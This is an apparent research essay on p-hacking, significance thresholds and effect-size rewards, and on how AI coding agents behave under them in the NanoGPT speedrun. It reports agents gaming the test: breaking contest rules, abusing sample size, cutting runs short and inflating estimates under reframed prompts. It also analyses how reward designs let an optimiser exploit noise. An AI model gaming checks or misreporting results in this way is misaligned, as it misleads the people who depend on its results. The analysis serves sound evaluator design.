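### Researchers or editors?

We can't tell from a histogram of published results who caused a step in it. BITSS's *Do statistical reporting standards affect what is published?* lists four possible causes that Gerber and Malhotra considered. Editors and reviewers may reject papers without significant results, and authors may not submit them. Authors may also enlarge the sample after narrowly missing significance, or search for a model or subgroup that gives a significant result. The first two affect which experiments are published, but only the last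 two change what an experiment finds.

*Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) separated what happened before submission from what editors and reviewers did. It examined 20,206 tests from 543 papers submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources* between 2013 and 2018, including rejected papers. For 162 of the papers, it had both a first and a final version. The results were already bunched around the 5% and 10% significance cutoffs when the papers reached the journal. Papers that editors rejected without review had more bunching than the rest, while reviewers were more favorable to papers with marginally significant results. These effects roughly cancelled out, so accepted papers had about as much bunching as rejected ones.

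The 2023 study also used a test meant to distinguish manipulation from selection. An editor who rejects everything with a p-value above 0.05 reduces the number of published results above that cutoff, but has no reason to prefer a p-value of 0.049 to one of 0.041. Without manipulation, then, there should be no more results between 0.045 and 0.05 than between 0.04 and 0.045, but there were significantly more. When Brodeur and colleagues corrected for rounding, however, this test and most of the others found virtually nothing. The humps remained visible in the corrected distribution, so rounding does not explain everything, but the correction weakens the statistical case that authors manipulated individual results.

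A survey of 143 economists in the same field provides more direct evidence. About 30% said they had dropped a study or held back a paper after a null result in the previous five years. Around half had ever reported only a subset of their outcomes or analyses. About a quarter had changed a hypothesis to match the results, nearly 30% had enlarged the sample after an analysis, and 18% had excluded or reclassified data after seeing what difference it made. Both kinds of conduct are therefore common. The survey does not show how much each contributes to the humps, and some of the papers had already been through review at another journal.

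Drug trials make a useful comparison, because much more money is at stake but the rules are stricter. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) analysed the main outcomes that sponsors reported to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They found no bunching just past the significance cutoff overall. But in small companies' phase III trials, the last stage of testing before approval, the number of results jumped at the 5% cutoff.

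Phase III trials also had more significant results than phase II trials, which come earlier. Large companies continued with a drug mainly when its early results were good, so the drugs that reached phase III were better than average. This selection explained almost all of the excess for large companies, but part of it remained unexplained for small ones. Similarly, if an agent screens ideas with one seed and tests the survivors with eight, its final tests should pass more often than its first ones, even if it never breaks a rule.

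### Stopping when the screen turns green

Companies also run experiments, with no journals involved. In an A/B test, a website shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compares, for example, how many buy something. In *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) studied 2,101 experiments on a commercial platform where customers could check the significance of their results daily. They estimated that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence (a p-value of 10%).

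The people who stopped tests early had no editor to please, and their own companies would have to live with a useless change. The harm was moderate. About three quarters of the tested changes had no effect, so about a third of the "discoveries" would have been false even without early stopping. Stopping early raised that to about two fifths. In *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, Miller and Hosanagar later looked for the same conduct in e-commerce tests and found little sign of it.

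### Should there be a threshold at all?

By 2018 most statisticians who wrote about the problem agreed that the 5% cutoff had caused harm, but they disagreed on what to do. *Redefine Statistical Significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) proposed lowering the cutoff for new discoveries to 0.5% and calling results between 0.5% and 5% "suggestive". The worked example shows what the lower cutoff would achieve when each arm has 8 seeds and good ideas have a true effect of 0.0014 nats.

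| | 5% cutoff | 0.5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate needed to pass (nats) | 0.00115 | 0.0018 |
| Power for a good idea | 64% | 28% |
| Share of passing ideas that are good, if 10% of all ideas are | 59% | 86% |
| The same, if 1% of all ideas are good | 11% | 36% |
| Exaggeration of a good idea that passes | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

The ideas that pass are much more likely to be real, but most good ideas now fail, and the estimates for those that pass are further from the truth. The proposed remedy is to collect more data. In the example, using about 17 seeds per arm instead of 8 would restore the power to 64%. Collecting more data is easier for someone who can buy computing time than for someone who has to recruit patients.

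However, the lower cutoff does not change the incentive. The history of the economics journal suggests that when the convention changes, results can bunch around the new cutoff instead. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, flexible analysis produced false positives at a 1% cutoff more than a fifth of the time.

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) replied in *Justify Your Alpha* that no single cutoff can suit every study. The harm done by false alarms and missed discoveries varies between studies, so researchers should choose a cutoff for each one and defend it before they see any data. The same reasoning applies to code edits. A false pass does little harm if the edit is easy to undo, but a great deal if the edit goes into a training run that occupies a data centre for months. Researchers who set their own cutoff have one more choice to exploit, but this matters less for an automated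 experiment, where the evaluator can set the cutoff and the agent cannot change it.

McShane, Gal and colleagues (2019) went further in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, arguing that the p-value should be treated as continuous evidence rather than as a gatekeeper, and weighed along with data quality, the plausibility of the mechanism, earlier findings, and costs and benefits. Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019) made a similar appeal in *Retire Statistical Significance*, published in *Nature* with more than 800 signatories. One of their examples was a pair of studies on anti-inflammatory drugs and a heart rhythm disorder. Both estimated a 20% higher risk, but only one result was significant, because the other study was less precise. The researchers behind the less precise study wrongly reported that the two conflicted.

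In *The Incoherence of Science Reform*, Munger quotes a finding from a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The effect on how people voted was "large enough to be meaningful in a close election" but not significant at the threshold registered beforehand. Munger blames a conflict between two sensible practices. The experimenters registered many outcomes, since extra ones were easy to measure, and then made the threshold stricter to account for all of them. This left too little statistical power to detect an effect that could decide an election.

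Ioannidis, whose argument about false findings had done much to start the debate, defended the threshold. In *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses* (2019), he warned that without fixed rules, people with an interest in a result would interpret it in their favour. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argued in *P-value Thresholds: Forfeit at Your Peril* (2019) that a claim has not been tested if no outcome counts against it.

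Opponents of thresholds can reply that sixty years of significance testing did not prevent biased readings either, but their own remedy depends on experienced readers who weigh several kinds of evidence, and a reward must be a number. Ioannidis's point about predefined rules is therefore the stronger one for automated experiments, though it does not require a threshold. Fixing the calculation beforehand protects against biased readings, and a program can calculate a reward for effect size by a fixed rule just as well.

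### What carries over to machines

A language model rewarded for significance has the same incentive as a doctoral student to push a result past the cutoff when it narrowly misses. By 2026 there was some evidence on whether AI agents do this when someone asks them for a significant result.

A program that rewards every statistically significant result has no equivalent of a journal editor, who might reject a paper or favor a marginal result. An excess of significant results in an agent's complete record would therefore have to come from the agent or from the loop that selects its ideas, which makes the cause easier to find than it was in economics.

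Concern for reputation only partly applies to automated agents. Simmons and colleagues expected disclosure rules to work because a researcher who breaks them has to write something false, which can end a career. An agent has no career to lose, so its evaluator would have to build the deterrent into the reward, for example with a payment scheme that makes empty trials unprofitable.

The greatest difference is in the time and labor needed to collect data. The Open Science Collaboration needed 270 contributors and about three years to repeat 100 experiments. Repeating the worked example takes 16 training runs, or less than seven hours on a single machine if each run takes 25 minutes, as in the set-up of Si and colleagues. An evaluator can rerun every result that passes, on seeds the agent has never seen, before rewarding it.

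But when experiments are easy to run, it is also easier to search for a lucky result. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, discusses a formal model of this by Fishman and Sekeres. Economics papers commonly include about 50 checks of whether a result survives a different analysis. The model suggests that, because AI has made analyses so much easier to run, keeping the rate of false discoveries the same would now take about 7,000 checks.

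Complete logs are also new. A loop can record every run, including the failures that a human would have left unpublished. The nearest equivalent in human science is the trial registry. According to The Medicine Maker's *A Matter of Trust*, Ottaviani credited the discipline of registration with much of the good news from the study of drug trials. But registration alone is not enough. GLO's *Do pre-registration and pre-analysis plans reduce p-hacking and publication bias?*, a discussion paper by Brodeur and other economists, covers 15,992 tests from randomised trials. There was no apparent difference in manipulation between registered and unregistered studies, but registered studies that had also committed to a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. Similarly, a log helps only if someone uses it to count the attempts behind each success or to hold the agent to a plan.

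Hullman doubts that any of these safeguards is a general measure of good science. AI systems have begun to review scientific papers, and Hullman found 23 recent works that proposed signals of quality for them to look for, including statistical significance, replication and preregistration. Hullman calls the choice among them a "reward design problem", since authors will produce more of whatever the reviewer favours and neglect the rest. The proposals treat signals borrowed from the reform movement in human science as reliable, although that movement never settled which ones are.

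A real improvement can fail to replicate because the test is too weak. Rerunning an experiment with new seeds protects against seed noise, but not against an error that recurs in every run. For example, if an agent's edit lets the model train on the validation text, the validation loss will fall on every new seed, and the false improvement will replicate each time.

Hullman also calculated how much two of the signals, significance and exact replication, help with different decisions, using a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to psychology studies. Both helped in deciding whether an effect is large compared with its noise, but neither was any better than existing knowledge of such studies for deciding whether an effect has the right sign.

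Other researchers have called for a halt to AI reviewing until someone builds a reviewer that authors cannot game. Hullman thinks no such reviewer is possible, and that designers should instead state what each signal is supposed to reveal, which decision it feeds into, and how people are likely to adapt to it. In a blog post on the same argument, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), Hullman adds that it is hard to predict what a significance requirement would do to machine learning, a field that has advanced mostly by small improvements on shared tests.

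This criticism applies less to an agent that edits training code than to one that writes papers. The evaluator of a code edit only wants to know how much the edit really lowers the loss, and can measure that as precisely as the computing budget allows. No comparable measurement exists for a paper's scientific value, so a designer who rewards an agent for whole papers faces the same disagreement the reformers had.

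## How do AI agents behave under a significance requirement?

Most of the evidence comes from a contest whose rules include a significance test, and from experiments in which people prompted agents to analyse data. No one adjusted an agent's weights in either case according to whether its result passed. These findings therefore show how existing agents behave when they must pass a test to reach a goal, but are only weak evidence of what training on a significance reward would do.

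### A test at the door and a race behind it

The contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, from which the worked example takes its noise figure. Entrants train a small language model on a fixed stream of web text until its validation loss reaches 3.28 nats, the level that Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 reached in 45 minutes. By February 2025 entrants had cut the time to about 3 minutes. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) gives the rules and record history. Each new record had to come with enough training logs to show, at p < 0.01, that its mean loss was at most 3.28, and entries that passed this test were ranked only by time.

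A newer branch of the contest, the optimiser track, keeps the model and the data fixed. Entrants may change only the optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight updates) and related settings such as the learning rate. The track ranks entries by training steps instead of seconds.

Here, a recipe must pass the significance test to earn the graded reward. The test compares the recipe's average with a fixed threshold rather than with another recipe's average. Only one average is noisy, so the standard error is σ/√n, without the factor of 2 in the worked example.

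A loss far below 3.28 earns nothing extra, so an entrant whose loss is lower than necessary should shorten the run until the loss is only just low enough to qualify. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) gives the average losses of several entries on the optimiser track, and *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) gives the average loss of a tuned version of the Muon optimiser over ten public runs.

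| Entry | Steps | Mean loss | Distance below 3.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamH | 4,875 | 3.2741 | 0.0059 |
| MuonH | 3,325 | 3.2782 | 0.0018 |
| NorMuonH | 3,250 | 3.2778 | 0.0022 |
| NorMuonW | 3,250 | 3.2789 | 0.0011 |
| Muon, tuned | 3,250 | 3.2787 | 0.0013 |
| KL-SOAP-H | 3,125 | 3.2780 | 0.0020 |

AdamH, by far the slowest entry, clears the loss threshold by a wider margin than the others, which all finish within about 0.002 nats of it. Entrants chose their step counts to finish close to the threshold, as the rules encourage, though the same clustering would look suspicious in a journal. Because the final losses would cluster with or without manipulation, detecting it requires examining how the runs were selected.

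The entrant also chooses how many runs to submit, and with more runs the mean loss can be closer to the bar. When the standard deviation between seeds, estimated from the submitted runs, is 0.0014 nats, the mean must be about 0.0032 nats below the bar with 4 runs, 0.0012 with 10 and 0.0005 with 40. An entrant who submits 40 runs instead of 10 can therefore let the mean loss rise by about 0.0007 nats to gain speed, without improving the method.

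### One record and its p-value

A record that three students submitted to the time track in May 2026 allows an estimate of the resulting speedup. They made a small change to the model's attention layers, adding 36 adjustable numbers, which brought the mean loss down to about 3.275 at the old record's 1,440 steps. They then used this improvement to cut 30 steps from the schedule.

| Recipe | Steps | Seconds | Loss, mean ± standard deviation of 10 runs |
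|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.27941 ± 0.00145 |
| Old record, cut short | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.28316 ± 0.00093 |
| New record | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.27865 ± 0.00105 |

Cutting the old recipe by 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds and raised the loss by 0.00375 nats. At that rate, the 0.0007 nats gained by submitting 40 runs instead of 10 would save about 0.3 seconds, more than half of the new record's improvement. The estimate is rough, but it shows that the incentive to run more seeds is real.

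The students reported that the new recipe lowered the loss by 0.00076 nats relative to the old record, with a p-value of about 0.0014. That p-value fits a different comparison:

$$t_{\text{bar}} = \frac{3.28 - 3.27865}{0.00105/\sqrt{10}} \approx 4.1, \qquad t_{\text{old}} = \frac{3.27941 - 3.27865}{\sqrt{(0.00105^2 + 0.00145^2)/10}} \approx 1.3.$$

The first ratio tests the new recipe against the bar and gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0014. The second tests it against the old record and gives about 0.10. The new recipe therefore met the significance requirement easily, but the same runs do not establish that its loss was lower than the old record's.

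The change was meant to make a shorter training run good enough, so the fair comparison is with the old recipe at the same 1,410 steps. The difference there is 0.0045 nats, about ten standard errors. The improvement is real, but its size can't be determined from the entry's passing or even from the p-value. An agent rewarded only for passing could have earned its reward by training the old recipe for longer.

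The old record's ten runs in the table would have failed the significance requirement, with a p-value of about 0.12. The students ran them on a different processor model from the official one, so this doesn't prove that the old record was undeserved. But a recipe tuned to barely meet a threshold will often miss it when somebody else runs it. The new recipe did better on a second machine, where 11 runs gave a mean of 3.27890 and a p-value of about 0.006.

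Some failures to replicate are too large for seed noise to explain. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) reran an optimiser-track entry that the leaderboard lists at 5,625 steps. The run never reached the target and ended at 3.28449, three standard deviations above it. A difference in the set-up is a likelier explanation than an unlucky seed, and running more seeds on the original machine would not have revealed it.

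### Ten thousand runs

In May 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI models, used its idle processors to run two coding agents on the optimiser track: Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that results had to clear a statistical noise floor, so that a recipe could not win because of a lucky seed. After two weeks Claude's recipe needed 2,930 steps and Codex's needed 2,950, compared with the human record of 2,990.

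The agents built on human work, and they failed to improve on the baseline in one stage that accepted only new ideas. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the contest's rules.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the project's archive, holds 10,428 runs. Codex made 8,224 of them, nearly four times as many as Claude, but finished 20 steps behind Claude, so making more runs evidently wasn't enough. The comparison is unfair to Codex in one respect, because staff had to restart Claude after it stopped working, and Claude then found a new human method that became part of its record.

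The logs contain one case in which an agent considered rerunning a candidate with a new seed in the hope of a better result. About 46 hours into its first session, Claude had a candidate at 3,025 steps that had not cleared the noise floor. It wrote in its log that a reseed would be "a lottery". After some further adjustments failed, it declared its existing recipe final and stopped.

Rerunning a recipe in fresh batches until one passes can fairly be called a lottery, though the odds can be good. For example, if a recipe's true mean is 0.0007 nats below the 3.28 bar and runs have a known standard deviation of 0.0014, a batch of ten passes a 1% test about 23% of the time. With five fresh batches of ten, at least one passes 73% of the time. Such a recipe does reach 3.28 on average, so the claim that it meets the bar is true, but the evidence from all fifty runs might not support a record at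 that step count. One terse note is weak evidence that an agent is disposed to refuse such reruns, particularly when that agent often stopped early.

The agents also logged a "margin" for each result. A monitoring report listed +0.00439 for a Claude recipe at 2,950 steps over 31 runs, and +0.00422 for a Codex recipe at 3,027 steps. A later table listed +0.00446 for a Codex recipe at 2,949 steps over 8 runs. Prime Intellect does not define the margin. It is unlikely to be simply how far the loss fell below 3.28, because an agent with 0.0044 nats to spare would have cut more steps.

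The figures make more sense as that distance multiplied by √n, which puts results with different numbers of runs on one scale. A threshold the company used in August, a mean of 3.27859 over eight runs, is 0.0040 on this scale. If the same threshold applied in May, which is a guess, the three results cleared it by roughly 5 to 12%. The 31-run recipe would then have had a mean only 0.0008 nats under 3.28, which would have failed with eight runs. Using 31 runs is legitimate if the agent chose that number beforehand, but not if it kept adding runs until the recipe passed.

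The significance requirement also applied to each recipe as a whole, not to its individual parts, so the agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any until staff had them strip the recipes down. In the most thorough round of this pruning, removing harmful components and retuning some settings improved Claude's record by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

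### Taking the sample size away from the agent

Prime Intellect changed the test for its next experiment because models in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass it and had cut training runs short. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs of agents built on 18 models, each with eight processors and no internet access.

To claim a record, an agent now ran a single command that trained its recipe on eight seeds it could not change. A locked program accepted the claim if the mean result across the seeds beat 3.27859. Prime Intellect estimates the probability of passing by luck at about one in a thousand and says the threshold is close to the contest's own rule. A second AI system audited every run hourly. After it had filed hundreds of reports without finding any cheating, the company switched it off.

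The contrast with the earlier runs suggests that the rules mattered, but the models had also changed. And when an agent can't choose its sample size, we can't tell whether it would have misused that choice. Fixed seeds also don't prevent repeated attempts. If an agent submits 100 recipes that are exactly at 3.28, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will pass.

Small differences in the significance requirement also change the results more than one might expect. The tuned Muon baseline is listed at 3,250 steps on the public leaderboard, but it needed 3,290 steps under the August bar. Its ten public runs have an average loss of 3.27866 nats, which would miss the August bar by 0.00007 nats, a small fraction of the standard error.

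One feature of the August experiment tested how agents treat noise when nobody checks. The instructions gave a figure for the seed noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and those runs cluster near the top of the results. In 42, the agent went further and found that the loss varies even on a fixed seed. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can compare two recipes on shared seeds and see smaller differences for the same cost. If the two recipes' losses have a correlation ρ across seeds, the standard error becomes

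$$s = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

If the two arms' results on the same seed have a correlation of 0.75, eight shared seeds are as informative as 32 separate seeds per arm. Sharing seeds is the useful way to respond to a significance requirement, because the agent reduces s by designing a better experiment. It learns more about its ideas and also passes more often.

In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best validated results ranged from 2,726 steps for Claude Fable 5 to 3,240 for Kimi K2.7, compared with a human record of 2,600. Another agent, built on GLM 5.3, set no record. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, and the company continued only the most promising of at least three attempts. Fable 5's lead over the rest is therefore convincing, but the ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 means little.

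A program that applies the test also has to apply the right one. *Leaderboard*, a shared page where AI agents post results on the optimiser track, requires a single run to score below 3.275. For an average μ over n runs, it gives the condition as

$$\frac{3.28-\mu}{\sqrt{n}} < 0.005.$$

The formula divides by √n where it should multiply, and its inequality points the wrong way. As written, four runs averaging 3.29 would qualify, although they miss the target, and a single run at 3.26 would not. The condition consistent with the single-run rule is (3.28 − μ)√n > 0.005, which four runs meet with an average below 3.2775. Correcting only the inequality would make the test harder to pass with extra runs. The page lists just three baseline results, so there is no sign that an agent exploited the mistake, though an optimiser trained on that formula would have found it quickly.

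### What agents do with a near miss

Almost all the August agents found similar ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes much of the difference in their results to how they handled uncertain evidence. Weaker models abandoned families of methods after testing one seed and treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. They also discarded small gains that did not meet the threshold on their own. Stronger models tested borderline ideas on three seeds and ran eight only when their noise estimate justified it.

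The worked example shows what the weaker models lost. A true improvement of 0.0007 nats looks harmful in 36% of single-seed comparisons, 27% of comparisons with three seeds per arm, and 16% with eight. Requiring each change to be significant by itself rejects true improvements even more often. Four such changes each pass an eight-seed test 26% of the time, so all four pass in about one case in 200. If their effects add up, the four tested together give an improvement of 0.0028 nats and pass 99% of the time.

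Stronger agents also retried changes that had failed earlier. Opus 5 retuned a setting under a new recipe and set a new record. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, and one late retest improved the result by 31 steps. An agent would miss these improvements if it took every nonsignificant result to mean that the change does not work.

Language models seem prone to sort results this way even when no contest is involved. McShane, Gal and Duhachek found that the models treat results on either side of 0.05 as different in kind, as many human researchers do. In work by Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), agents' verdicts shifted more than the estimates behind them. If that holds generally, an evaluator should not base a reward on the agent's statement that an effect is significant. The program should compute the verdict from the logged runs, so that the agent's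 wording cannot affect it.

In one stage of the May runs, for example, Claude wrongly stated that it had done all the repeat tests and Codex had done none. Claude had missed Codex's tests because their files followed a different naming scheme.

Asher and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents will search for significant results when a person asks them to. They ran 640 analysis sessions with Claude and Codex, using data from published political science studies that found little or no effect, and varied how hard the prompts pressed for a significant result. When the pressure was open, the agents refused to search for one, and their estimates barely changed. But when a prompt asked for the upper bound of plausible estimates and presented this as honest reporting of uncertainty, both agents searched through alternative analyses and returned inflated estimates.

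The refusals are encouraging, since at least 18% of the surveyed economists admitted to the conduct that the agents refused. But the refusals depend on the agent recognising a request as misconduct, and a reward for significance involves no request. Training with that reward would reinforce whatever the agent did before getting a significant result, including a search that it regards as thoroughness. Prompting experiments can't show how long the refusals would last under such training.

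### From contest rule to training reward

In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026), the engineer behind Prime Intellect's experiments, proposed training models on the speedrun. The reward would be positive when a model beats the last record and zero or negative when it doesn't. Bakouch reported no results from such training.

If every record earns the same reward, the proposal shares a flaw with the significance reward, because the reward doesn't depend on the size of the improvement. Fable 5 improved on the baseline by 564 steps. An agent that submitted this improvement as one record would earn one reward, while an agent that released it five steps at a time could earn more than a hundred, so agents would learn to hold progress back. Counting only the final record in each session would remove that incentive, but an improvement of five steps would still earn as much as one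 of 564.

Tian and Yang, whose agents learn from the scores of their own scripts, use a prompt that tells agents not to trade loss against running time. It keeps the contest's requirement of a 3.28 loss, then gives credit for both a shorter running time and a lower loss. Each 0.001 nats below 3.28 counts as much as saving about 20 seconds, down to a loss of 3.25. The students' 30-step cut was what the contest's rules were meant to reward, but under this prompt it would count as a wasted attempt because it gained speed by raising the loss. However, the requirement is a fixed threshold on the measured loss, with no test against seed noise.

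*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) also uses no significance test. Its agents work on the optimiser track, and the evaluator stops each run when the loss first reaches 3.28. The final score is the average number of steps over two seeds that the agent has not used. Every step saved improves the score, and there is no significance cutoff that agents can aim to just meet. However, luck with those two seeds also affects the score directly.

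## What does a reward for effect size teach an optimiser to do?

An effect reward has no cutoff for an agent to aim at, so pushing a result across any particular line gains next to nothing. The main argument for the rule is that the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that over endless reruns it averages out to the true effect:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{eff}}] = \mathbb{E}[d] = \delta.$$

If the evaluator counts every result, a worthless change earns nothing on average, a harmful one loses reward, and a change four times as good as another earns four times as much. Testing more worthless ideas doesn't help, because their effect rewards tend to cancel out, whereas twenty such tests would earn one significance reward on average. An agent also can't gain by splitting its progress into smaller releases, as it could if every speedrun record earned the same reward.

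The evaluator also has to set the number of seeds in advance. Suppose an agent tests a worthless change with 8 seeds per arm and stops if the estimate is positive. If it is negative, the agent runs 8 more per arm and reports the average of all 16. Positive first results count in full and negative ones count only half, so even though the agent hides nothing, the reported estimate averages 0.2 standard errors above zero, or 0.00014 nats.

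Even with a fixed plan, the average reward for effect size is the same with one seed per arm as with 600. An agent that has to pay for its own computing time therefore does best by running one seed per arm, and anyone who relies on its individual results gets very noisy estimates.

### The best of twenty

The average reward overstates the true effect when an agent tests many ideas and collects the reward only for the one with the largest estimate. If 20 ideas all have no effect, the largest of their 20 estimates averages 1.87 standard errors above zero. With 8 seeds per arm, that is 0.0013 nats, nearly the average reward for submitting a single idea with a true effect of 0.0014 nats.

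| Worthless ideas tested | Average best estimate, in standard errors | Upper bound, in standard errors | Average best estimate with 8 seeds per arm (nats) | The same with 1 seed per arm (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.0007 | 0.0020 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 0.0013 | 0.0037 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.0018 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.0023 | 0.0064 |

The upper bound for k ideas is s√(2 ln k), which Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives for any set of bell-curve errors, whether or not they are independent. The proof is short. For any positive number t,

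$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max d_i]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t \max d_i}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t d_i}\right] = k\,e^{s^2t^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives a bound of (ln k)/t + s²t/2, which is smallest when t = √(2 ln k)/s. The bound is a good approximation only when k is very large. At k = 20 it is still about 30% too high.

Because the best estimate grows so slowly with the number of ideas, an agent can raise it much more by making its tests noisier. If none of its ideas works, an agent with 320 training runs can expect a best estimate of 0.0013 nats from testing 20 ideas with 8 seeds per arm, but 0.0053 nats from testing 160 ideas with one seed per arm.

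These figures assume that every idea gets its own baseline runs. If 20 ideas share the same 8 baseline runs, luck in the baseline shifts all the estimates by the same amount, and the best of the 20 estimates averages only 0.0009 nats.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that if someone ranks options by unbiased estimates and picks the top one, its true value will on average fall short of its estimate. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. With three options that are all worth zero, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard errors. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard error apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. The 0.54 figure comes from Smith and Winkler (2007), which corrected a simulation error behind the originally published 0.22. Most edits to training code have effects well below one standard error, so an agent that picks the edit with the highest estimate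 will, on average, overestimate its effect by nearly as much as if all the edits were equally good.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the problem is the over-optimistic estimate, not necessarily the choice. If all the tests are equally noisy and the agent has no other information about its ideas, the one with the highest estimate is the best bet. That is enough for a search loop that only has to decide which edit to keep, but an evaluator that rewards the agent in proportion to the estimate also rewards luck. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between measuring the excess against the true value of the selected option and measuring it against that of the truly best option. The excess reward is the first of these, and it is at least as large as the second because the selected option cannot be better than the best one.

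Picking the highest estimate becomes a mistake when some tests are noisier than others. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results*, imagines 2,000 trials of health interventions whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. Half of the trials have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have noise with a standard deviation of 3. The noisy trials fill all the top places, although their interventions are no better. On average, the true quality is half the measured result in the precise trials and a tenth of it in the noisy ones. Once the results are scaled down by these fractions, hardly any interventions from noisy trials belong in the top ten.

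In the running example, if the true effects of an agent's ideas have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0007 nats, an estimate of 0.0042 from 8 seeds per arm suggests a true effect of about 0.0021. The same estimate from one seed per arm suggests a true effect of only about 0.0005, but it earns the same effect reward of 0.0042.

Some American states have rewarded schools in a similar way, for measured gains in test scores. In 2001 California paid bonuses of up to $25,000 to teachers in the schools whose scores had risen most. North Carolina gave awards each year to the 25 schools with the largest average gains. Kane and Staiger, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, found that the smallest tenth of North Carolina's elementary schools were 23 times as likely to win as the largest tenth. An average over fewer pupils varies more, so small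 schools also made up most of the worst performers. About three quarters of the variation in yearly changes in fourth-grade mathematics scores was temporary. An agent can make its results noisier more easily than a school can, by running one seed instead of 8.

Hu and Tang measured the problem in AI systems by scoring instructions both on the questions a loop used for selection and on 600 others. When models rewrote their own instructions, the final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection questions, but by only 1 to 5 points with 256. Hu and Tang also examined GEPA, a program that evolves instructions for a language model. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's own score rose by 38.8 points on a question-sorting task, where the real gain was 19.2. On a set of mathematics problems, its score rose by 6.2 points, although the new instructions were really 0.9 points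 worse than the original.

A loop partly corrects itself if it compares each new candidate with the recorded score of the current winner. A lucky winner leaves an inflated record, so the next candidate has to be better or luckier to beat it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. The gains they observed against earlier winners were overstated by about half as much as their model predicted for fresh tests, which fits the idea but doesn't prove it. When the loop uses recorded scores, the total effect reward equals the final record minus the starting score, so it includes only one winner's luck. If the loop instead reruns the winner on fresh seeds before each comparison, the total includes luck from every round, and later rounds don't cancel it.

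Investors have the same problem when they try many trading strategies on past prices. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) reduce a strategy's measured performance according to how many others its inventor tried. An evaluator of AI agents could make this correction only with a complete log of the agents' attempts.

### When failures cost nothing

Many loops don't charge the agent for failures. They discard a change that seems to hurt and return to the previous code, so the reward is effectively the larger of d and 0. The same floor applies, whatever the official formula, if an agent can keep its bad results to itself. With a floor, the average reward is

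$$\mathbb{E}[\max(d,0)] = \delta\,\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{s}\right) + s\,\varphi\left(\frac{\delta}{s}\right).$$

This is the expected-improvement formula from Bayesian optimisation, which *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) derives from the same bell-curve assumption. In Bayesian optimisation, the spread describes uncertainty about how good a candidate is, so a wide spread includes a real chance of a large gain. But the spread in the reward formula, s, is only the noise of the test, so any gain from it will vanish on a rerun.

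For a change with no true effect, the formula gives an average reward of 0.4 standard errors. Its slope with respect to the standard error s is φ(δ/s), which is positive for any true effect δ, so a noisier test always raises the average reward. An optimiser can therefore earn more by running fewer seeds, whereas a significance reward encourages more seeds if the change really helps.

| Seeds per arm | Worthless change, floored effect reward (nats) | True effect of 0.0007, floored effect reward (nats) | True effect of 0.0007, significance reward |
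|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00079 | 0.00119 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.00028 | 0.00076 | 0.26 |
| 32 | 0.00014 | 0.00070 | 0.64 |
| 128 | 0.00007 | 0.00070 | 0.99 |

With one seed per arm, a change that has no effect receives a slightly larger reward on average than a real improvement of 0.0007 nats receives with 8 seeds per arm. Even a change that makes the model worse by 0.0007 nats receives an average reward of about 0.0005 with one seed per arm.

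Running more tests makes this worse. An agent with 16 runs can test one worthless idea with eight runs per arm and earn 0.00028. If it instead tests eight worthless ideas with one run per arm, it earns 0.0063 in total, about 23 times as much. Splitting the runs this way also multiplies the significance reward for worthless ideas by eight. Under the plain effect reward, with losses counted, both plans earn zero.

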